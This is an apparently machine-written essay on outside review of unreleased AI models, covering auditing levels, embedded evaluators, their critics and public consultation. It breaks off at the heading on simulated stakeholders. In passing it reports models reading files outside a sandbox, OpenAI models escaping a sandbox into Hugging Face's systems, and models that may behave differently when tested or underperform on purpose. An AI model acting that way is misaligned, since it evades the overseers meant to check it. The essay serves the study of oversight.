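# Whether outside reviewers, real or hypothetical, can meaningfully evaluate an AI model before release

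## What outside review of an unreleased model involves

In an outside review, people or organisations that the developer does not employ examine an AI model or the developer's documents about it. Most of the models reviewed are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and a model might also act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers therefore test a new model before they offer it to customers, and some invite outsiders to take part in this pre-release evaluation. The practice goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI began giving outside groups early versions of its models, starting with GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

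Most of the testing still happens inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside testers' input contributed to its risk judgments and its launch decision. People disagree about how much outsiders add to this process. They also disagree about whether a developer can get some of the same benefit by consulting a hypothetical outsider, who may be a critic it imagines, a colleague playing the part, or a language model answering in someone else's name.

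### The parties

The developer trains the model, chooses which outsiders to invite and, in most cases, decides on release. Outsiders normally need an invitation because only the developer has the model until release. One non-profit evaluator a developer may invite is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how much AI models can do without human help. METR lists fifteen reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. METR evaluated those after release with no company involved.

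Commercial evaluators do similar work under contract. Anthropic engaged Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack the protections meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking. Governments have their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI says the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Developers also recruit individual experts, such as virologists, chemists and security professionals, for their knowledge of a dangerous field. These experts need no background in evaluating AI.

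People who will use a model or be affected by it have a much smaller part in outside review. OpenAI mentions "collective alignment projects", in which it seeks the public's views on how models should behave, and advisory groups of physicians and well-being specialists. It treats all of these as separate from its third-party assessments.

### What reviewers examine

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. A risk report has a wider scope and presents a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains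 whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may remove sensitive text from the public version, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists.

Other reviewers examine the model itself. The simplest arrangement is black-box access, which lets a reviewer send inputs and read outputs but not inspect the model's internals. METR had close to this kind of access to Mythos 5.1. It sent requests through an API, the interface programmers use, and could also read the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. Some reviewers get deeper access, and much of the debate over testing is about how much difference that makes.

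"The model" can refer to more than one version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, and differ only in their safeguards. Fable has extra filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and goes to vetted users. To learn the worst the model could do, a reviewer needs a version without refusal training or filters, but testing what a member of the public could get out of it requires the filters to be in place.

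Trajectory Labs' work shows why the safeguards themselves are worth testing. Its testers spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and, Anthropic reports, never got a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from that model alone. In four sessions they got one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Testing a version without safeguards could not have revealed this method, because that version has no filters to get around.

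### Where review falls between training and release

During training, a developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots. Any of these may differ from the version that customers eventually receive. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 on the final snapshot, but the biology and chemistry experts generally worked with an earlier one without safeguards, which the company describes as representative. METR had ten business days with the model.

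An early reviewer can influence the work more but may be studying a version of the model that nobody will ever use. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends reviewing the design of tests early, while the developer can still change them. Repeating the developer's tests, however, may require a nearly identical version of the model.

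Review of a risk report follows a different schedule. Anthropic's report of August 2026 described its models as of July 15. In the September 1 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company based its judgment of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) largely on the arguments in that report. METR published its reviews of two sections of the report on October 20 and November 5, seven and nine weeks after the card. Those reviews may improve the next report, but readers of the card did not have them on release day.

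Some outside reviews are not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. A company can use a model on its own systems long before customers have access to it. This is one reason some evaluators favour embedded assessments, where outsiders have access comparable to an employee's.

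### Two ways of classifying the work

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the tests, check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe, or ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure only general knowledge of microbiology rather than a model's ability to help make a weapon. Robustness means checking whether the developer's conclusions hold up under different methods, either the assessor's own tests or deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, and checking claims is secondary.

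OpenAI classifies outside reviews by what the reviewers do. In one category, independent evaluations, reviewers apply their own methods to a particular risk. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered areas including long unsupervised tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

OpenAI uses methodology review when outsiders could not realistically run the tests themselves. Its example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, so OpenAI retrained it that way itself to measure the worst case. Few groups outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted, and explained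 why it rejected the others.

In expert probing, specialists use the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a structured survey. For its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts versions without safeguards. The experts devised their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Such scores can vary a good deal between experts. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise on Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

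The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Purpose, in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme | What the outsider does | Nearest form in OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Reruns the developer's tests | None |
| Confirmation | Reviews the design of the tests or the reasoning from their results | Methodology review |
| Robustness | Applies its own tests | Independent evaluation |
| Robustness | Attacks the safeguards | Red teaming, which OpenAI treats separately |
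| Supplementation | Lends specialist knowledge or capacity | Expert probing, in part |

OpenAI's biology panel supplied knowledge the company lacked, which is supplementation. It also tested the company's claims about novices against scenarios the company had not written, which is closer to robustness.

METR's review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a small number of evaluations itself. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. METR reached its own judgment, but largely from the developer's data, so calling the review "independent" leaves unclear whose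 evidence and methods it used.

### Hypothetical assessors

The Frontier Model Forum also allows a developer's own staff to do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work, in which case no outsider is involved. "Hypothetical assessor" is not an established term. Here it describes an outside reviewer whom the developer imagines, has a colleague play, or simulates with software. These three forms are quite different in practice.

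Anthropic's policy describes a hypothetical outside reviewer, whom the company uses to help decide whether a real one must see the full text of a risk report. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if the missing text is something "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important in judging the overall risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the official responsible for the policy, or the trust that helps oversee the company can each make that finding. If the report also covers a model above a set threshold for automating AI research, the company must bring in an external reviewer.

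An internal team acting as an outside reviewer is made up of real people assigned to find fault, but they work for the developer. Anthropic (2025) had its Alignment Stress-Testing team review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR reviewed the report separately, and Anthropic published both reviews. The two kinds of review can also inform each other. According to METR (2026), when it reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a draft of the internal team's review and five passages missing from the public version.

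A simulated stakeholder is a language model prompted to respond as a member of a group with an interest in the model under review. For example, a company about to release a tutoring model could describe the product to a language model, prompt it to answer as the parent of a ten-year-old, and ask what would worry that parent most.

Developers already use language models in roles similar to that of a simulated stakeholder. Anthropic prompts one to imitate a human attacker when it tests its cyber safeguards. It also gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Fable 5.1 card, with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but listed some omissions. Neither is strictly a simulated stakeholder, since the attacker has no stake in the product and Mythos 5 did not represent any group of people. Anthropic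 has been cautious about simulated people in at least one test, of online influence campaigns, whose result it classed as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated.

### When a review is meaningful

An outside review is meaningful only if the reviewer can detect what matters, is free to report it, and can affect the release decision. An incident during the testing of Fable 5.1 helps show why these conditions are separate.

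An outside partner put the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, and let it submit programs to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to see. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught this and its own evaluations did not. Outside reviewers can therefore detect problems at least sometimes. How often they do depends on what they can learn from a developer's documents and from tests of the model. If the review uses simulated stakeholders, it also depends on how closely they match the people they stand in for.

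Anthropic described the incident in the system card without naming the partner. It also acknowledged two further observations by outside partners that it could not describe without a third party's approval. Reviewers' freedom to report depends on their contracts and on who pays them, who grants them access, and who has to approve publication. A hypothetical reviewer, such as a simulated parent, has signed no confidentiality agreement, but the public will hear its answer only if the developer shares it.

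Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and released the model. That may well have been right, since the model did not hide what it was doing and changed nothing outside the test. Whether a more serious finding would have stopped or delayed the release depends on when it arrived, who had the authority to act on it, and whether any law required them to.

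## Four views of review by outside organisations

Four positions recur in the argument over whether outside review can meet those conditions, and they overlap. Four of the eight people who wrote a leading paper on placing evaluators inside AI companies also signed a leading paper on auditing, and OpenAI invites outside testers while objecting to one form of outside control. People differ mainly over whether the current problem is too little checking, checking in the wrong place, checking that nobody has to act on, or checking that costs too much.

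### Auditing works and should become standard

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for outside review in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper has 48 authors, some from organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR. They argue that publishing more documents will not settle whether a model is safe, because companies have good reason to keep some safety information secret, such as the weak points of their safeguards, and most outsiders could not interpret it anyway. The public also cannot simply take the company's word, because the people who judge whether a model is ready work for a business that wants to sell it. Other industries deal with this by letting an outside expert, such as a financial auditor, see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

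The paper cites tests by the UK and US government institutes as evidence that this can work for AI. Those tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The paper also predicts that audits will reward careful companies. At present a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and customers and insurers have trouble telling the two developers apart.

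Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part gives a false picture of the whole. An auditor might find good controls on a company's public chatbot while its staff use another version with much wider permissions. A company might also defend its public interface well but leave its model weights vulnerable to theft. Even a sound result can go out of date within days if the company adds a tool or loosens a filter.

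No audit can rule out every error, so the authors want auditors to state how much confidence each audit supports. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

AAL-1, limited assurance, covers one system over a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch filters on and off, and see a small amount of internal information. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment, and they may miss abilities that take unusual skill to bring out. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The paper roughly estimates the price at $300,000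 to $600,000 and counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff, read records of decisions and incidents, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can expose sloppiness, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore, but it can still miss problems outside the sample or a training run that the company has worked to hide. The audit might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become practical by mid-2026. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

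AAL-3, high assurance, is an audit lasting years. Auditors may examine any system or decision, including the internals of every model, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes that would invalidate their earlier findings. Someone other than the company must pay them. The audit should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but a company might still avoid detection by tampering with the monitoring itself.

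AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to work even if a company tries hard to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, hardware checks and tamper-evident logs show what the company's computers have been doing, and whistleblowers can earn bounties. The approach borrows from arms control, and the paper suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this degree of proof. It estimates that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, it describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but expresses hope that heavy investment might make both achievable during 2027.

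The hardest objection is that the tests themselves may be unreliable. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) applies Goodhart's law to AI: once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve it and lose sight of what it was supposed to track. Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in models, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in a test and act differently once in use.

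Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They want auditors to choose their own measures, keep their test questions from the company and, from AAL-2 upwards, use access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. These remedies would help, but AAL-1 still depends heavily on observing how a model behaves in tests. The labels may also mislead readers who don't know how much AAL-1 leaves out. Brundage and colleagues note that in finance the public tends to read an audit as a guarantee against fraud, which auditors never promised.

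### Testing at release looks in the wrong place

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a model just before launch is not enough. By then, the company may already have used it internally to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. A test in the final weeks cannot prevent any harm this use has already caused.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples of what could go wrong in that period. A misaligned model might run itself inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt the next model's training. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model operates. An outsider who can only send prompts to the finished model learns little about those procedures.

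The argument was strengthened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the escape, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The proposed remedy is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators have employee-like access and usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count two so far in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

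The paper argues that on-site evaluation can be both safer for the developer and more revealing than remote evaluation. Remote access to sensitive systems usually means sending credentials over the internet, where someone might steal them, whereas an evaluator in the building can use a company laptop in a supervised room. Evaluators on site can also follow up a surprising result more easily because the people who built the system are close by.

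Charnock and colleagues organise the design of such an assessment around seven questions.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
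| How long does it last? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews only where continuous ones are not yet possible |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Terms on all four, settled in advance |
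| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears of serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; a government body as the practice matures |

They prefer continuous review because a company's internal systems change quickly. A three-week review describes tools and permissions that may be different a month later. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may also choose moments when it expects good news, and one that knows the date of an inspection can tidy up beforehand. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may grow too friendly with them, so the authors suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

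The questions about publication and escalation matter most when a finding is bad. The agreement for the OpenAI investigation let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond a description of the work's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues want much narrower rules, under which a developer could redact sensitive details but not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions, and the developer would publish how it plans to act on the recommendations. METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal process for escalating a problem if Anthropic declined to fix it.

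The heads of the leading companies took up the idea in September 2026. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the central passage of an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams.

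Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access.

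Embedding would supplement the tests that outsiders already run. Charnock and colleagues still consider pre-release testing important, and leave it aside only because it seldom requires evaluators to work inside the company. Their proposal has most trouble with the case where a company hears a serious warning and carries on. The board can order a halt, but it is part of the company. Apollo Research, which supports embedding, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

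### Access without standards or powers lends unearned credibility

Critics of these arrangements can accept that an evaluator inside the company sees more but still doubt that this amounts to oversight. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses this doubt. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

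Part of the case is that evaluators need standards as well as access. To produce evidence, they need a definite claim to test, a sound method, and an agreed way to decide whether the claim has passed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of this kind. Without them, two competent teams could examine the same systems and reach opposite verdicts, and a reader would have little basis for choosing between them. Apollo Research would address this by building each embedded evaluation around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators would try to verify or refute.

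The other part is about power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor acts for a government, while Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises a more general argument by the group's co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it.

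Critics argue that a weak review can do harm because people treat an outsider's name as reassurance. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies that build and sell AI also help to design its evaluations. The results then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation, so a flattering but shallow review could help to persuade legislators that they need not act. Gyges goes further and says that the plan to embed METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but the weakness of the arrangement does not prove that motive. Charnock and colleagues concede a milder concern, that the public may feel safer than it should if it learns only that a review took place.

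Some evaluators are trying to supply the missing standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the Forum's separate standard on independence full of loopholes, including that it cannot stop evaluators from worrying whether the company will invite them back.

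The strongest point against the critics is that reviewers without formal powers have already achieved something. METR published its report on four companies' internal agents without needing the companies' approval, and Anthropic quickly acted on some of the serious flaws METR found in its monitoring. Any future regulator would also need people who know how to do this work, and few organisations have them. The critics can fairly answer that repairing a monitoring system is cheap, whereas holding back a finished model could cost a company far more. The pilot does not show how Anthropic would have responded to advice to hold back a model.

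### Review costs time, exposes secrets and can hand over control

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that, at the US government's request, the company first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step towards a wider release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

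The argument's premise is that delay also does harm. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and they go without that help while access is restricted. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that judgment was right, the delay is harder to justify. OpenAI objected to a government process that limits who can use a finished product, not to outside testing in general. Outside experts attacked the model's safeguards before the preview, and OpenAI planned for that work to continue during it.

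Some supporters of auditing are also wary of relying on governments. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they do not want any single institution to hold too much power over AI oversight.

Charnock and colleagues respond to other concerns that developers may have about embedded assessments, including the loss of trade secrets. Evaluators in an office may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their task. They may also pick up know-how, such as the way engineers improve an agent's performance, and later take it to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest limited permissions, company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They argue that under strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary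 employee, who may be free to move to a competitor at once.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court may demand what an evaluator wrote, as a US federal court did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore create evidence against itself that would not exist if it had refused. The authors say that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because a review can reassure the public only if it can also find wrongdoing.

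Reviews also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and evaluators are scarce. The OpenAI investigation was supposed to take two days on site but took six. The evaluators had so much material that they used AI to help analyse it, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

One problem with these objections is that developers are not the only ones harmed when they go without review. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Developers suffer from such failures too. OpenAI reported that the incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research. An assessment that prevented the incident would have cost little by comparison, but it is uncertain whether one would have prevented it. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests, and an evaluator might not have noticed.

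### The factual questions that divide them

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a rare disaster, but much of it depends on questions that evidence could help to answer.

- How much of the serious risk can outsiders find from documents and from testing a model shortly before release? The more they can find this way, the better the case for inexpensive audits at AAL-1. If most of the danger comes from internal use, evaluators need to be inside the company, and much earlier.
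- Do models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use? If they often do not, a good result means less, whoever ran the test.
- Do evaluators soften or withhold findings when they depend on a developer for access, money or future work? Bak-Coleman and Gyges think the pressure is serious. Supporters of auditing think that disclosure rules, waiting periods and other sources of funding can contain it.
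- Do developers delay or change a release because of an outside finding when no law requires them to? If they do so even when it is expensive, the lack of formal powers matters less than the critics suppose.
- How much delay has review caused, and how often has it leaked secrets? The concerns that Charnock and colleagues list are mostly about what could happen, and a record of actual leaks or long delays would make them weigh more.

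## Whether affected people, or simulations of them, should also review a model

Most outside reviewers are specialists, and people disagree about whether those who will use a model or be affected by it should review it too. Some think specialists are enough, because only technical tests can uncover the most severe risks. Others want patients, parents and speakers of less common languages to take part, because they know about harms that specialists miss and have a claim to be heard. A more recent proposal is to have a language model simulate these people's views when secrecy, cost or time makes it impractical to ask them.

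### Relying on specialists

A reviewer can't tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen without knowing which laboratory steps are hard. Testing whether the model can escape from a sandbox requires someone to build the sandbox and read the logs. Most parents and patients couldn't do either kind of evaluation, and inviting large numbers of them to try a version without safeguards would be dangerous.

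People who judge a model one answer at a time may also overlook effects that appear only at scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a public survey on how its models should behave, notes that a participant might like a political message written for people like them without considering that a campaign could send millions of tailored messages. OpenAI decided it needed "more deliberation and expert input" before making more consequential changes.

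This reasoning is convincing for biological weapons and hacking, where the harm does not depend on what users think of the model's answers. It is less convincing where the harm depends on a person's language, health or circumstances. For example, an expert in London may not know what a believable scam looks like in Nairobi.

### Including affected people

Supporters of wider participation argue that if affected people know things specialists don't, a review without them will miss problems. They also argue that, out of fairness, affected people might deserve a say in a decision that affects them even if they had nothing new to tell the developer.

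*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the knowledge local evaluators bring. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. For a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the evaluation. In an earlier exercise, Kenya's analysis of answers in Kiswahili found that models added a disclaimer but still gave partial instructions for something harmful.

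The July exercise also used software to score answers automatically, and the scores were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Kenya's did, but the institutes leading the exercise controlled the scoring. This is good evidence that local knowledge matters, but weaker evidence for involving ordinary members of the public, since the Kenyan staff were specialists too.

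Adan and colleagues also found that people can contribute to an evaluation with little influence over it. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The African co-authors were credited with collecting images but had no part in the design or analysis. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain the division of labour. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the sample documents access to a model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

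The argument about fairness predates modern AI. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning, described a "ladder" of citizen participation that ranked ways of involving the public by how much power citizens gained. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) applies a similar test to AI, distinguishing participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People whose data train a model without their consent or payment are doing work, and a one-off focus group counts as consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide how to build a system and whether to build it at all.

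Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company takes credit for involving people who had little influence. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) repeats the warning and also cautions against confusing inclusion with participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a precedent in office technology, where large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve their products and save time and money. Customers got somewhat better products, but the people who helped with the design did not necessarily benefit and were unlikely to gain any power.

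Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A focus group that improves a product succeeds if the aim was to learn something, but it does little for people who wanted a say in whether the company should make the product. A general-purpose chatbot also affects so many people that somebody has to choose who will represent them, and so far the developer has usually made that choice.

### What OpenAI's consultations did

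*Collective alignment* compared the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Each person saw five to twenty prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

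The survey led to some changes. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. The company refused to allow more closely tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, although participants had supported allowing both.

OpenAI consulted participants about rules for future models, and no participant tested an unreleased one. Of the four answers to each prompt, one came from GPT-4o, which was already public, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions. The company also chose the prompts and decided which changes to make, and it acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants. In Sloane and colleagues' terms this is consultation, though it did change the document.

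A follow-up shows how much a summary of public opinion can leave out. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers, many of which participants had written. They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, in about three-quarters of the comparisons.

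Hitzig and colleagues also made a condensed version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. It predicted the rankings about as well as the full set, but they caution that it often reflects the biases of participants' dominant views. A developer that reads only the condensed version could therefore miss a minority's objection, possibly an important one.

OpenAI's consultation with clinicians dealt more directly with a model's behaviour. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated answers or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, comparing an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. They found that the updated model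 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm.

Those figures compare the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, so they do not measure how much the update improved on the version of GPT-5 it replaced. Clinicians from the same network as the raters had helped define a good answer, and agreement between raters ranged from 71% to 77%. OpenAI published the results after updating the model and does not say whether it made the comparison before the update. It mentions user research as part of its process, but the ratings it reports come from clinicians, whose perspective differs from that of their patients.

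Clinicians tested ChatGPT for Clinicians before its release in 6,924 conversations covering patient care, documentation and research, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. By OpenAI's count, physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The testers were among the product's intended users, so affected people did examine it before launch. However, patients whose care might depend on the answers are also affected, and a high score does not show whether the clinicians' comments changed anything.

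OpenAI received much less welcome advice about a planned "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT produce erotica. In October 2025 the company announced an *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) to advise it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly gain access. OpenAI kept developing the feature despite these warnings.

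OpenAI later put the project on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the decision followed concerns from employees and investors. The company's age check had also mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. The council was right to worry about minors, but it is hard to tell how much its advice contributed to the decision.

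The council also disagreed with the survey participants, who had supported erotica for adults. OpenAI notes that the participants had not weighed children's safety or emotional reliance. This supports the specialists' view, but it also shows that asking the public differs from asking the people most at risk. A general survey of adults would give little weight to a fourteen-year-old who gets past an age check.

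Organisations that speak for such groups often have to wait until a product is out before they can test it. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media published its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens, reportedly finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A similar test before launch would have given OpenAI a chance to fix these failures before teenagers used the product.

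### Using simulated stakeholders

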